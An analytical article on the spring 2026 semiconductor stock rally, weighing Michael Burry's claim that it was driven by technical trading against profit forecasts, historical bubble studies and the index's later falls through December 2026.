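On 30 March, chip stocks were roughly where they had started the year, although memory prices had nearly doubled and Micron had just forecast record profits. The war with Iran had pulled down the whole stock market, so part of the rally that followed was a recovery. But chip stocks soon rose far above their old highs, and in late April Burry argued that this was because of the way people were trading.

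### The war and the recovery

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, as Morningstar reported. Iran then effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil, and oil prices soared. The S&P 500 fell 5.1 percent in March and 4.6 percent over the first quarter, according to Morningstar's *A wild first quarter comes to an end*.

Large technology companies did worse than most. A version of the S&P 500 that weights every company equally gained 0.7 percent in the quarter, according to ETF Trends' *S&P 500 Posts Worst Quarter Since Q3 2022* (2026). The chip index fell more than 16 percent from its February high to its March low, according to StockCharts' *Semiconductors Explode Higher*. Chip stocks had to rise about 19 percent from that low to recover the loss, and by 8 May they were about 35 to 40 percent above their February high.

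| Date | Event | Market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 March | President Trump suggests the war could end within two to three weeks; TrendForce forecasts another large rise in memory prices | S&P 500 up 2.9% |
| 8 April | Two-week ceasefire with Iran | S&P 500 up 2.5%, oil below $95 a barrel |
| Mid-April | TSMC and ASML raise their outlooks | S&P 500 passes its January record |
| 23 April | Intel and Texas Instruments report results | Intel up 24% the next day |
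| 28 April | The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI missed its revenue and user targets | Chip index down 3.6% |
| 29 April | Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon report results | Alphabet rises, Meta falls |
| 5 May | The US announces the end of offensive operations against Iran; AMD reports results | S&P 500 and Nasdaq-100 close at records |
| 8 May | Employers added 115,000 jobs in April, against 65,000 expected; news of a preliminary deal between Apple and Intel | S&P 500 closes at 7,398 |

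The ceasefire figures come from Scripps News' *Oil plunges below $95 as the Dow surges 1,300* (2026), and the jobs figures from Advisor Perspectives' *Parabolic Semiconductor Rally Is Pricing In 2028 Already* (2026). In mid-April, PBS's *Wall Street hits record as S&P 500 continues 2-week rally* attributed much of the market's recovery to hopes for peace and a full flow of oil from the Persian Gulf.

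A ceasefire was especially good news for chipmakers because the war had threatened their supplies. Shin-Etsu, a Japanese maker of silicon wafers and chip-making chemicals, had withheld its forecast for the year because of the disruption, according to Daily H.E.A.T. (2026), a fund manager's newsletter.

Hopes for peace explain when the rise began much better than they explain its size. Between the end of March and about 11 May, the chip index gained 64 percent and the S&P 500 nearly 17 percent, according to *Why semiconductor stocks are suddenly flashing warning signs*, a Reuters report in Inside Retail. If chip stocks normally move twice as much as the market, the recovery would account for a gain of about 34 percent. Reaching 64 percent would then require a further 22 percent rise from that level.

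The rally doesn't match the movement in oil prices either. Oil fell below $95 on 8 April but was back at $108 by 30 April. The chip index still rose another 20 to 24 percent between 20 April and 8 May.

### The winning streak and the 200-day average

The chip index rose on all 18 trading days from 31 March to 24 April, its longest winning streak on record. The last gain came the day after Intel reported results, amid what Benzinga (2026) described as a wave of strong earnings and analyst upgrades.

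The usual figure for the index's rise in April is 32.3 percent, which made it the best month since February 2000. But Daily H.E.A.T. labelled that figure preliminary and published it before April's last trading day ended. The final figure was probably higher, judging by SOXL, a fund that aims to return three times the daily move of a similar chip index. SOXL gained 164.3 percent in April, according to Morningstar's *The Semiconductor Rally Lifted April ETF Flows to $167 Billion* (2026).

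If an index returns r in a day, a triple-leveraged fund like SOXL returns 3r, and 1 + 3r is never more than (1 + r)³. SOXL multiplied its investors' money by 2.643. The cube root of that is 1.38, so its index must have risen by at least 38 percent. The chip index has somewhat different weights from SOXL's index, so it could have gained a little less than 38 percent.

On 24 April the chip index was 48.3 percent above its 200-day average, the mean of its last 200 closing values. By early May, SOXX was 62 percent above its own 200-day average. Prices had risen unusually fast, but this measure leaves out profits, so it can't be used to judge whether they were too high.

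Suppose a stock has traded at $100 for 200 days. The company's expected earnings then rise by 60 percent, and so does the share price. The stock is now about 60 percent above its 200-day average, but its forward P/E hasn't changed. If the price stays at $160, the average rises to $130 after 100 days, which narrows the gap to 23 percent, and to $160 after 200 days, which closes it.

On 20 April the chip index was more than 16 percent above its 50-day average. Jonathan Krinsky of the brokerage BTIG said that such a level had historically led to weaker short-term returns, the Miami Herald reported. But the index rose by more than 20 percent over the next three weeks or so.

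Traders also pointed to the relative strength index, which compares recent gains with recent losses on a scale from 0 to 100. SOXX's 14-day reading was near 85 on 24 April, the highest since 2011, according to Benzinga's *Michael Burry Just Did Another 'Big Short'* (2026). But a 14-day measure will be very high after 18 straight gains, so the reading adds little information beyond the streak.

### Burry's "technical" explanation

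After trading ended on 24 April, Burry disclosed that he had bought put options on SOXX. They had a strike of $330, about 27 percent below the fund's next closing price, and expired in January 2027. "What is happening now is technical," he wrote, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Michael Burry Bets Against Red-Hot Chip Stocks*. Traders call a move technical when it comes from how people trade rather than from a change in what companies are likely to earn. Burry mentioned the distance from the 200-day average, which alone can't distinguish between these causes.

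Some investors openly described their approach as momentum buying, the simplest kind of technical move. Jack Ablin, chief investment officer at Cresset Capital, told Reuters that his firm would hold chip stocks "even if they get expensive", as long as they had positive momentum. DePorre (2026) wrote on 8 May, in *I Traded the Dot-Com Bubble and This AI Frenzy Is Different*, that the people chasing chip stocks knew prices were stretched and mostly planned to sell at the first sign of slowing momentum.

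These remarks show that momentum buying existed, but not how much of the rise it caused. Other technical buying is easier to measure because it follows rules. Short sellers, trend-following funds, leveraged funds and option dealers may all have to buy when prices rise, whatever they think of the companies.

### Short sellers and trend-following funds

A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less. If the price rises, the losses can force the short seller to buy the shares back, or "cover", which pushes the price up further.

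Investors abandoning bets that prices would fall probably helped to start the rally. Traders at Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan thought this was the main cause of the jump on 31 March, according to Barnert's *Bearish positioning is driving stocks more than prospects of Mideast peace*. Pension funds were also due to buy shares at the end of the month. Goldman's traders rated the day's activity at only four out of ten, so prices had jumped without much trading.

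Short covering lifted the whole market, and chip stocks with it, but it doesn't explain why chip stocks rose so much more than other stocks. In the following week, according to Goldman data reproduced in Tickmill's *Institutional Insights* (2026), short positions in US exchange-traded funds fell 11.5 percent, the largest weekly drop in a decade, led by funds that hold large companies. But hedge funds also sold more US technology stock that week, in dollars, than in any week for over five years. Software made up about 60 percent of that selling, though hedge funds were net sellers of nearly every kind of technology stock.

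Trend-following funds use algorithms that buy what has been rising and sell what has been falling. These and similar funds bought $86 billion of stock worldwide in the five trading days to about 16 April, a record pace, according to Goldman figures in *Hedge fund stock buying hits $86 billion as Iran peace hopes* (Mackenzie, 2026). Goldman estimated that they might buy another $70 billion over the next five trading days.

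Only part of this money went to chip companies. Goldman had expected slightly over half of such buying to go into US stocks, and chip companies made up about 18 percent of the S&P 500. On those proportions, they received about $8 billion of the $86 billion, equal to 0.06 percent of the roughly $13 trillion that the companies in the chip index were worth. Buying on that scale can raise prices slightly, especially if few holders want to sell, but it is unlikely to have caused much of a 50 percent rise.

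### Leveraged funds

SOXL, the fund that gained 164 percent in April, is designed to return three times its index's daily return. It must start each day with investments worth three times its investors' money, so it has to buy more after every rise. It gets the extra exposure mostly through contracts with banks, which usually buy the shares to protect themselves.

The table shows a fund with $100 million of investors' money on a day when chip stocks rise 5 percent.

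| | Start of day | After the rise | After rebalancing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investors' money | $100 million | $115 million | $115 million |
| Exposure to chip stocks | $300 million | $315 million | $345 million |

The fund makes $15 million and must buy $30 million of exposure to get back to three times its new size. If chip stocks fall 5 percent instead, the fund has $85 million left and its exposure is worth $285 million. It needs only $255 million of exposure, so it sells $30 million. In both cases the fund trades in the direction the market has just moved, usually near the end of the day.

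SOXL had $13.6 billion in assets in December 2025, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *SOXL’s $13.6 Billion Fund Faces Rebalancing Drag* (2025). At that size, a 5 percent one-day rise in its index would require the fund to buy about $4.1 billion of exposure that day.

But Morningstar found that SOXL's investors withdrew $9.6 billion in April, steadily taking profits as the fund rose. A fund with triple exposure buys $2 of exposure for each $1 it makes, and sells $3 for each $1 that investors withdraw. The withdrawals therefore made SOXL sell about $29 billion of exposure over the month.

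If SOXL began April with the same $13.6 billion as in December and investors withdrew money at an even pace, it would have gained about $16 billion that month and bought about $31 billion of exposure, roughly offsetting its sales. If it was smaller at the end of March than in December, it was probably a net seller.

Funds that bet against chip stocks also have to buy after a rise, because their losses leave them with less money to bet. Here too, investors had the opposite effect by putting $2.3 billion into SOXS, a fund that gains three times as much as chip stocks lose in a day. That money created nearly $7 billion of new bets on a fall.

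The Asian economic research body AMRO (2026) concluded that whether leveraged funds make markets more volatile depends on whether other flows offset their trades and how concentrated they are. Over April as a whole, other flows offset these trades at the largest chip fund, though leveraged funds could still have exaggerated the moves on particular days. AMRO's most extreme example, a group of Korean funds that each track only Samsung or SK Hynix, didn't begin trading until 27 May.

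### Option dealers

A call option gives its holder the right to buy shares at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share price rises. The dealer who sells the call usually wants to profit from the fee without betting on the stock, so the dealer buys some of the shares as protection.

Advisor Perspectives' *Gamma And Momentum* (2026) explains the effect with an option whose value changes by 50 cents for each $1 move in the stock. A dealer who has sold a call on 100 shares buys 50 shares as a hedge. When a rise in the stock increases that 50 cents to 60, the dealer buys 10 more. If many people have bought calls on the same stock, a rise in its price forces dealers to buy shares, which can push the price up further.

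Investors were buying calls. On 10 May, SpotGamma's *The AI Trade Roars* (2026) reported that trading in calls on several AI companies had exceeded trading in calls on indexes. SpotGamma sells options data, so it has an interest in presenting options as important.

Feedback is usually strongest when a company has few shares available to trade. Shares of the car rental company Avis, for example, rose from about $150 in late March to nearly $850 within weeks, then fell back to $150. Investors had sold short nearly 90 percent of its available shares. Intel was worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so dealers would have had to buy far more shares to move its price as much.

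Dealers can also dampen price moves. If they have bought more options than they have sold, they hedge by selling shares when prices rise and buying when they fall. At the end of March, dealers as a group had sold far more options than they had bought, so their hedging amplified the rebound. By early May, according to Advisor Perspectives, they had one of the largest opposite positions on record, so their hedging should have been slowing the market's rise.

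That figure covers dealers' total positions, and their positions in a single stock can be very different. Dealers' positions can also change within hours. On 6 May traders had sold about 35,000 calls that would gain value if the S&P 500 passed 7,360 that day. When other buyers pushed the index towards that level in the afternoon, the sellers rushed to buy their calls back. SpotGamma calculated that this switched dealers from selling as the index rose to buying as it rose. The episode shows that hedging can speed up a rise in a single afternoon, but neither SpotGamma nor Advisor Perspectives estimates how many Intel or AMD shares dealers bought over the six weeks.

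### Who bought and who sold

Several groups of investors, including hedge funds, were selling chip stocks. "Hedge funds have not been chasing," Vincent Lin of Goldman Sachs said in the bank's *How Hedge Funds Are Trading Semiconductor Stocks* (2026), published on 22 May. Over the previous month, Goldman's hedge fund clients had made larger net sales of chip stocks than of stocks in any other US industry group. In the week to 24 April, they had made their largest cut in technology positions since July 2024. They sold $1.90 of shares they owned for each $1 of short positions they bought back, according to Msika's *Goldman says hedge funds use US stock rally to cut risk*.

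Another Goldman report seems to contradict this. It found that hedge funds had raised their tilt towards technology by 8.5 percentage points, the largest quarterly increase on record, according to NewKerala's *Hedge Funds Double Down on AI Stocks; Chipmakers Lead Wall Street Bets* (2026). Both reports can be right if the funds bought before the rally and sold during it. Hedge funds still owned a lot of chip stock in May, and Lin described their selling as profit-taking.

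Small investors in South Korea trade SOXL heavily. They bought $22.9 billion of it in 2025 and sold even more. In April they bought $2.39 billion and sold $4.29 billion, according to ETFGI's *Korean Retail Investors Continue to Be Active Purchasers of Overseas Listed ETFs* (2026). Their net sales of $1.9 billion were about a fifth of the money that left the fund. Their largest net purchase was SOXS, a fund that rises when chip stocks fall.

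Korean small investors also sold at home. In April, they sold a record 15.5 trillion won more of shares on the country's main stock market than they bought (Financial News, 2026). They remained net sellers of US stocks in May and became net buyers only in June, according to *South Korean Retail Investors Shift to Net Buying of U.S. Stocks* (Hong, 2026). But they kept most of their US holdings, with net sales in the first half of May equal to just 0.11 percent of the total, according to Bloomingbit.

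The clearest evidence of buying comes from funds without leverage. Technology funds took in a record $14.2 billion in April, including $3.7 billion for the chip fund SMH. Roundhill's new fund of memory-chip companies took in $2.4 billion, nearly all of the $2.5 billion it held at the end of the month.

Lin named two other likely groups of buyers, small investors and managers whose clients compare them with an index. Such managers can be under pressure to buy stocks that have already risen, which is also momentum buying. If chip stocks make up 15 percent of an index and rise 60 percent, they add 9 percentage points to its return. A manager who holds half as much in chip stocks falls 4.5 points behind and may buy more to avoid falling further behind.

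These flows cannot prove what caused the rise, because every purchase of a share is also a sale by someone else. If all holders decide after good news that a stock is worth 20 percent more, its price can rise 20 percent with hardly any trading. Investors may also put money in because prices have already risen. The inflows to technology funds fit Burry's explanation, but they would probably look much the same if investors were reacting to better profits.

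The case for forced buying is strongest for 31 March, when trading was light and traders saw investors closing bets on a fall. Demand from short covering fades once short sellers have closed their positions, as Webull pointed out, so it is a poor explanation for the gains in May.

### Profits and the rest of the market

Profit forecasts also rose. On 1 January, analysts expected chip companies in the S&P 500 to earn 62 percent more in 2026 than in 2025. By mid-May they expected about 95 percent more, according to figures from the data company LSEG that Reuters reported.

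For each $100 earned in 2025, the forecast for 2026 had therefore risen from $162 to $195, or 20 percent. The chip index had gained 66 percent by 8 May. If its companies' forecasts also rose 20 percent, investors were paying about 38 percent more for each dollar of expected 2026 profit (1.66 ÷ 1.20). Higher forecasts would then account for a little over a third of the gain, after allowing for compounding.

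Some of the forecast revisions came before April, so they explain even less of the six-week rally. But as with Micron, forecasts for later years may have risen faster, and analysts may have been too cautious.

Some smaller companies' gains are harder to justify. Rambus, which designs memory-related chips, was up 68 percent for April just before reporting results, although analysts expected its quarterly revenue and earnings per share to be only about 8 percent higher than a year earlier. AMD gained 74 percent in April without publishing any results, though Intel's report had given investors a reason to expect stronger sales of server processors.

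The falls in late April can support either side. On 27 April, just after Burry disclosed his bet, SOXX dropped 2 percent without major industry news. The next day the chip index fell 3.6 percent on the report about OpenAI, a large buyer of computing power. Daily H.E.A.T. interpreted that drop as nervous traders looking for an excuse to sell. But investors who cared only about momentum would have had little reason to react to OpenAI's revenue, and weaker AI demand would reduce chip companies' profits.

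Burry's claim therefore seems partly right. Investors were paying much more for each dollar of expected profit, and some were buying because prices had risen, but profit forecasts were also rising quickly. There is better evidence for this voluntary momentum buying than for the claim that leveraged funds or option dealers drove the rise.

Most other stocks did far less well. Only about 46 percent of stocks rose on 8 May, according to DePorre, while the chip fund SMH rose about 4.5 percent. A fund that holds the S&P 500's companies in equal amounts gained 0.3 percent that day and was still below its February high. The S&P 500 was at a record going into the following week, but barely half of its stocks were above their 50-day averages.

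These counts include AI companies, so the share of other stocks that rose was probably lower. By 11 May, chip and memory companies had accounted for 70 percent of the S&P 500's $5.1 trillion gain in value in 2026, according to Michael O'Rourke of the brokerage JonesTrading. If peace or a stronger economy had been the main cause of the rise, the gains should have spread much more widely.

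## The comparison with 1999 and 2000

The run-up that Burry had in mind ended on 10 March 2000. The chip index stood at around 500 late in 1999 and nearly doubled in the last six weeks before the peak, according to Meisler's *Liftoff or Top* (2026). It closed at about 1,333 on 10 March. Dow Jones' *Top-Performing Nasdaq Stocks Are Partying Like They Did near the Peak* (2026) puts its loss by 2002 at 84 percent. An index that falls that far must then rise 525 percent to recover. This took the chip index more than 17 years, according to a Bloomberg report written as the index neared its old record and carried in ICTbusiness' *Spain Continues Building Its Telefonica Stake*.

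Chip companies were making plenty of money at the time. Intel, then the largest, earned $7.3 billion in 1999 and $10.5 billion in 2000, and worldwide chip sales rose 37 percent in 2000.

No single event set off the fall. The Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates since June 1999, and in March 2000 investors began to worry that many internet companies would run out of cash. Chip sales were still growing, and Intel's shares didn't peak until the end of August. On 21 September, Intel warned that its quarterly revenue would fall short, and its shares fell 22 percent the next day. Internet and telecoms companies then cut their orders for equipment, and many customers turned out to have more chips than they needed. Worldwide chip sales fell 32 percent in 2001, and Intel's profit fell 88 percent, to $1.3 billion.

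The chip index peaked in 2000, about six months before Intel's warning. Record profits in the spring of 2026 were good evidence of demand at the time, but chip companies had also reported record profits just after the 2000 peak.

### Matching the charts

On 6 May 2026, Burry laid the chip index's path since 2022 over its path from 1996 to 2000. The pattern and level were "closer than numbers alone would suggest", he wrote, as quoted by Jain (2026), in *Michael Burry Adds To NVDA, QQQ Puts*. On 2 June he compared two-month gains, which Suresh (2026), in *Dot-Com Bubble Deja Vu*, reported:

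| Two months to | Chip index | Nasdaq-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 March 2000 | +99% | +37.3% |
| 2 June 2026 | +92% | +33.4% |

The resemblance to 2000 was weaker when Burry wrote his post on 8 May. The chip index had gained about 64 percent in the previous six weeks, whereas it nearly doubled in the six weeks before the 2000 peak.

Gains this fast are rare, but the similarity between the two periods is weak evidence about what prices will do next. Burry's earlier window ends on 10 March 2000 because prices peaked that day, which nobody knew at the time. The later window starts just after the low of 30 March 2026 and ends on 2 June, the day he wrote, so it includes the whole rebound and none of the fall before it.

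The comparison changes with the period measured. Chip stocks in the S&P 500 had returned more than 900 percent in the five years to the March 2000 peak, compared with 470 percent in the five years before Barron's published *Chip Stocks Are In a Bubble. Here's More Good News*, which appeared before the 2026 rally. When Meisler mentioned the 2000 run-up on social media in April, many readers replied that the chart looked more like October 1998 or mid-1999, both of which preceded large further gains. Meisler also noted that the index had only tiny pullbacks in late 1999 but fell almost 20 percent in early 2026.

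Someone who can choose the period of history after seeing the chart will usually find a match. Suppose a chart has a 5 percent chance of resembling any given period by luck. Comparing it with 20 unrelated periods gives a 64 percent chance of at least one match (1 − 0.95²⁰). Being able to choose the scale makes a match even easier to find. A steady rise from 100 to 200 looks the same as a steady rise from 100 to 120 if each is plotted on a vertical axis fitted to its own range.

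A match would be more persuasive if someone had set the criteria for it in advance and then checked every earlier case that met them, including those where prices kept rising.

### The ten leading stocks

Burry also shared a comparison of the Nasdaq-100's biggest winners. The ten best performers gained an average of 784 percent in the year to 5 May 2026, compared with 622 percent for the top ten in the year to March 2000, according to IBTimes UK's *Today's Tech Stock Rally More 'Extreme' Than the Dot-com Bubble* (2026). The average for 1999 was 559 percent.

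Jonathan Krinsky of BTIG, not Burry, made the calculation. He chose the ten stocks that had risen most in each period, so the comparison doesn't show how a typical technology stock performed. The 2026 list includes the chipmakers Micron, Intel and AMD, but also the hard-drive makers Western Digital and Seagate, and Warner Bros. Discovery, a film and television company.

Sandisk's gain of 3,960 percent distorts the average, contributing 396 of the 784 percentage points. The other nine stocks averaged about 431 percent. Qualcomm, the best performer of 1999, had gained 2,620 percent, and the other nine leaders that year averaged about 330 percent. So even without the top stock in each group, the 2026 leaders had risen more. But Sandisk joined the Nasdaq-100 only on 20 April 2026, after most of its gain, so someone who had held the index for a year had missed nearly all of it.

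*THE BIG SHORT IS THE WRONG SCRIPT* (wsissener, 2026), a direct reply to Burry, objects that returns don't show how much investors are paying for profits. That is right. Sandisk's expected earnings, for example, grew almost as fast as its share price in the first five months of 2026. The figure of 784 percent shows how unusual the market was, but it is little help in judging whether the shares cost too much.

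### Were chip stocks as expensive as in 2000?

In late May 2026 the chip index traded at about 26 times expected earnings, compared with an average of about 21 over the previous ten years. If the ratio had gone back to 21 and forecasts had stayed the same, the index would have fallen 19 percent. Krinsky thought a fall of 25 to 30 percent was possible, but not one close to the 84 percent fall of 2000 to 2002, because company finances were "clearly better".

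Prices were much higher relative to profits in 2000. At its peak that August, Intel was worth about $500 billion, or 48 times what it earned that year. Cisco, which made the networking equipment for the internet boom, traded at more than 150 times its earnings, according to *Strategist Defends Semiconductor Rally Despite Bubble Fears* (Phillips, 2026). The chip index would have had to rise another 85 percent, with no change in expected earnings, to reach Intel's multiple.

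This comparison is flawed because Intel's profits then collapsed. Intel's peak share price was about 385 times its 2001 earnings. If chip companies earned half as much as expected, buyers in May 2026 would have paid 52 times earnings, not 26. Memory makers such as Micron also pull the index's ratio down because their multiples are low, although their profits are the most likely to shrink.

The cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio, or CAPE, deals with part of this problem by dividing prices by average inflation-adjusted earnings over ten years. The Miami Herald reported that it stood at 40.1 for the US market on 8 May, close to its level at the 2000 peak. But CAPE covers the whole market, not just semiconductor stocks, and its ten-year average understates current profits if they have risen permanently.

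People who reject the comparison with 2000 usually reply that today's companies are profitable. Burry answered that investors had said similar things in earlier booms, and he has a point about chip makers. The chip index didn't include the internet companies that were running out of cash in 2000, yet its members still lost most of their value. A stronger reply is that investors in 2026 were paying less for each dollar of profit than in 2000.

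Burry doubted that the profits would last. In his June post he criticised JPMorgan research suggesting that long-term agreements had ended the memory cycle. He argued that such certainty leads companies to build too many factories, and that "multi-year contracts are the feature that will become the bug". This is a plausible account of how a glut could start, but not of when.

### Two meanings of "bubble"

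Some people use "bubble" to mean a price far above what an asset is worth, while others use it to mean a large rise followed by a crash. The first definition requires an estimate of the asset's value, which is what investors disagree about. The second is easy to check, but only after prices have had time to crash.

A stock can crash even if it was fairly priced. Suppose a chip company's shares will be worth $160 if the AI boom lasts and $40 if it doesn't, and each is equally likely. A price of $100 is then fair, but the shares will fall 60 percent if the boom ends. A stock can also be overpriced and never crash, for example if it is worth $100 but trades at $150 and stays near that price for ten years.

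The economist Eugene Fama defined a bubble more strictly, as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", and argued that nobody had shown such declines to be predictable. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) tested that claim. Unlike chart matching, the study sets a rule and counts every case.

### What happened after 40 earlier run-ups

Greenwood and colleagues looked for US industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 cases between 1928 and 2012. They defined a crash as a fall in prices of at least 40 percent from any point in the following two years.

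By that definition 21 of the 40 crashed and 19 did not. The crash rate rose with the size of the run-up:

| Gain over two years, both in total and relative to the market | US industries that crashed | International sectors that crashed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |
| Any two-year period, for comparison | 14% | 24% |

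Average returns were less alarming. After a run-up of 100 percent, the 40 industries gained 7 percent on average over the next year and nothing over two years. The industries that didn't crash gained 46 percent in two years, which offset the losses of the others. Even the industries that crashed first rose another 30 percent on average, peaking about six months after the run-up first met the rule's criteria.

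The sample includes chip stocks as part of the "electronic equipment" industry. That industry met the rule in December 1999, rose another 31 percent by March 2000 and then fell 75 percent.

The chip index only just met the study's threshold in May 2026. It had risen roughly 150 percent from near 4,700 in early May 2024, while the S&P 500 had gained about 43 percent, so it had beaten the market by a little over 100 points. The relevant crash rate is therefore 53 percent, since the 80 percent rate applies to industries that beat the market by at least 150 points. This is a rough guide because the study's 40 cases include several industries from the same booms, such as those of 1929 and the late 1990s, and so provide far fewer than 40 independent tests.

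### The warning signs in May 2026

Greenwood and colleagues also found that run-ups were more likely to end in a crash when prices had accelerated, volatility had increased, more companies had issued new shares, younger companies had risen most and the market's CAPE was high. Trading volume didn't help to distinguish the run-ups that crashed from those that didn't. Sales growth didn't help in the US data either, because it was high in nearly all the run-ups. That weakens the argument that fast-growing sales make a crash unlikely.

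**Acceleration**, which the study measures as the share of a two-year gain that came in the second year, was the strongest sign in 2026. The chip index made all of its gain in the second year, since it was slightly lower in May 2025 than in May 2024. Lance Roberts of RIA Advisors wrote in Advisor Perspectives that the chip fund SOXX had gained 58 percent since mid-March. Acceleration also had the best statistical support in the US data, where it remained significant even after a strict correction for testing many signs at once.

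CAPE pointed the same way, at 40.1.

The age of the leading companies pointed the other way. Intel, AMD and Micron had been listed for decades and had risen much faster than Nvidia, which joined the stock market in 1999. Sandisk was newly listed, but its business was old, and it had been the second-best performer in the Nasdaq-100 in 1999. Roberts saw the same pattern as a danger sign, because the stocks that had crashed hardest a year earlier were leading the rise. His worry may be sound, but Greenwood and colleagues did not test that sign.

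The comparison was less clear for volatility. Individual stocks were making very large moves, such as AMD's 19 percent gain on 6 May, but the index had been rising steadily. The surge in chip-stock volatility that Axios reported came in June, after Burry's warning.

Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management and former finance professor, looks especially at new share issuance when judging whether there is a bubble. In Acadian's *We are Not in an AI Bubble*, he listed four tests: overvaluation, "bubble beliefs", heavy issuance of shares and inflows of money. In February he told Fortune (2026) that there was no bubble, or at least "not a bubble yet", because companies weren't issuing stock on the scale they had in 2000 and 2021. New listings were still scarce in late March, according to The Irish Times' *AI bubble fears cool but major IPO tests lie ahead* (2026).

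That changed during the year. Goldman Sachs (2026) described 2026 as already a record year for issuance, and Fortune (2026) reported that Lamont issued a warning in June, just before the rocket company SpaceX sold shares to the public. But these sales were across the whole market. Sandisk was buying back its own shares, the opposite of what this sign predicts for an industry about to crash. Jay Ritter, an economist who studies new listings, told Goldman that heavy issuance predicts low returns but only "works about 52% of the time".

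On 8 May, two of the five signs clearly pointed to a crash, one pointed away from it, and volatility and issuance were inconclusive. These signs are reason to take Burry's warning seriously, but they don't make a crash much more likely than the study's rate of about one in two.

### The case that it was no bubble

In early June, Denise Chisholm, a strategist at the fund manager Fidelity, made the most detailed case for the rally, on a podcast that Phillips wrote about. She said chip stocks had risen roughly 100 percent in a year, exactly in line with their earnings. In the past, industries that rose 70 to 100 percent beat the market the next year about 65 percent of the time. After allowing for valuations, she put the odds for chip stocks at about 70 percent.

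Chisholm also argued that the products were being used. In the internet boom, telecoms companies laid optical fibre that went unused for years, whereas data centres used Micron's memory "immediately" and lacked the computing power to meet existing demand. She accepted that chips were still a cyclical business, but thought the cycle might be lengthening from about three years to seven.

Her point about earnings doesn't apply to the chip index, which had gained about 164 percent in the year to 8 May. She was probably describing a group in which Nvidia has a much larger weight, and Nvidia's shares had risen only 62 percent in a year while its revenue grew 85 percent. The point about fibre is mostly right, although cloud companies had put some of that spring's DRAM into storage.

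Her odds are compatible with a high risk of a crash. In Greenwood and colleagues' list of run-ups, 22 of the 40 industries beat the market over the following year, but 7 of those 22 crashed within two years. An investor could therefore be right to expect another good year and still lose a lot of money by staying invested for a second.

### Paul Tudor Jones and the question of timing

Paul Tudor Jones came close to saying he planned to ride the rally and get out in time. On 7 May he told CNBC that the market felt like 1999, about a year before the peak, and that he had recently bought more AI stocks. "We've got another year or two to run," he said, as quoted by Jain (2026) in *Paul Tudor Jones Draws Apple II Parallel For ChatGPT, Claude Code*.

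Jones based this on two earlier booms, which followed the arrival of personal computer software in the 1980s and the commercial internet in the 1990s. Each lasted four to five and a half years, and he thought the AI boom was 50 to 60 percent complete. Those figures imply that it had between 1.6 and 2.75 years left, slightly longer than he said. Two past booms are a very small sample, and the estimate depends on when the AI boom began.

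Jones said that if shares rose another 40 percent, the stock market would be worth 300 to 350 percent of GDP, which would set up "breathtaking" corrections, according to investingLive (2026). He was buying more while warning that prices were heading for a fall. This is close to what Lamont calls bubble beliefs, when many investors think that prices are too high but will go higher.

Burry objected that people who hold on through such a rise are betting that they can sell near the top, as Jain (2026) reported on 11 May in *Michael Burry Warns Of A Complete Reversal Of Nasdaq 100*. The computer hardware industry of the late 1990s shows both the possible gain from holding on and the possible loss. It met the rule of Greenwood and colleagues in March 1999, a year before the Nasdaq peak, and rose another 113 percent in 17 months. By March 2001 it was 32 percent below its level when it first met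 the rule.

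## Chip stocks from 8 May to December 2026

The chip index kept rising for more than six weeks after Burry's post. It then fell heavily in July, October and November, while chip companies went on reporting record profits.

| Date | Chip index | Compared with 8 May | Compared with end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 May | about 11,775 | | +66% |
| 22 June (record close) | 14,634.72 | +24% | +107% |
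| 31 July | about 11,300 | −4% | +60% |
| 6 October | 13,217.82 | +12% | +87% |
| 20 November | about 8,409 | −29% | +19% |
| 4 December | 9,362.48 | −20% | +32% |

*Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026) gives the June record and July's loss of 20.6 percent. The figure for 20 November follows from the index's moves over the next two trading days.

On 4 December the index was slightly lower than on 20 April and had kept about half of the points it gained between New Year and 8 May. Someone who bought at the June record had lost 36 percent and needed a 56 percent rise to break even.

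On 20 November the chip index closed 43 percent below its record close, passing Greenwood and colleagues' 40 percent threshold for a crash. Measured by month-end values, it fell only about a third between the end of June and the end of November, which was not enough to meet the threshold.

### The summer falls

Trading became volatile before the peak. The index fell more than 10 percent on 5 June, and from 1 to 29 June it moved by less than 1 percent on only one trading day, according to the Bloomberg article in Advisor Perspectives. CJ Muse, an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald, said investors' biggest worry was whether the large cloud companies would keep increasing their spending after 2026. Those companies were still sticking to their plans.

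The index fell 6.3 percent on 1 July and 5.5 percent on 2 July, according to the Miami Herald's *Michael Burry warns AI stocks may be nearing a painful turn*. The Nasdaq lost less than 1 percent each day, so investors were selling chip stocks in particular. Burry linked the end of the boom to Samsung and SK Hynix's announcement of a huge chip-making complex in Korea, telling the Wall Street Journal, "I see that as the beginning of the end." New factories take years to build, so the announcement could only have changed investors' long-term expectations.

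On 3 July, TrendForce forecast that memory prices would rise much more slowly in the third quarter. That was bad news for companies whose profits had grown mainly because of higher prices. The forecast may explain some of the share price falls later in July, but not those on 1 and 2 July, unless traders had anticipated it.

Two crash signs that were inconclusive in May, volatility and share issuance, also became clearer. By the end of June, a measure of expected volatility in chip stocks had risen 83 percent for the year. SK Hynix was seeking $29.4 billion from a US listing, and in August Intel proposed a $15 billion share sale, according to a headline in 24/7 Wall St.'s *SOXX Archives*. Companies tend to sell shares when they think the price is good, though two large sales don't amount to widespread issuance.

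### October and the midterm elections

The chip index recovered to 13,217.82 on 6 October, then fell for eight trading days in a row, losing 15.7 percent. This was its longest losing streak since October 2008, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026). The slide has no well-supported explanation. The International Monetary Fund warned that month that AI-related assets could fall if investment or profits disappointed, and that borrowing and concentrated holdings could make the fall worse. It did not say that this was already happening.

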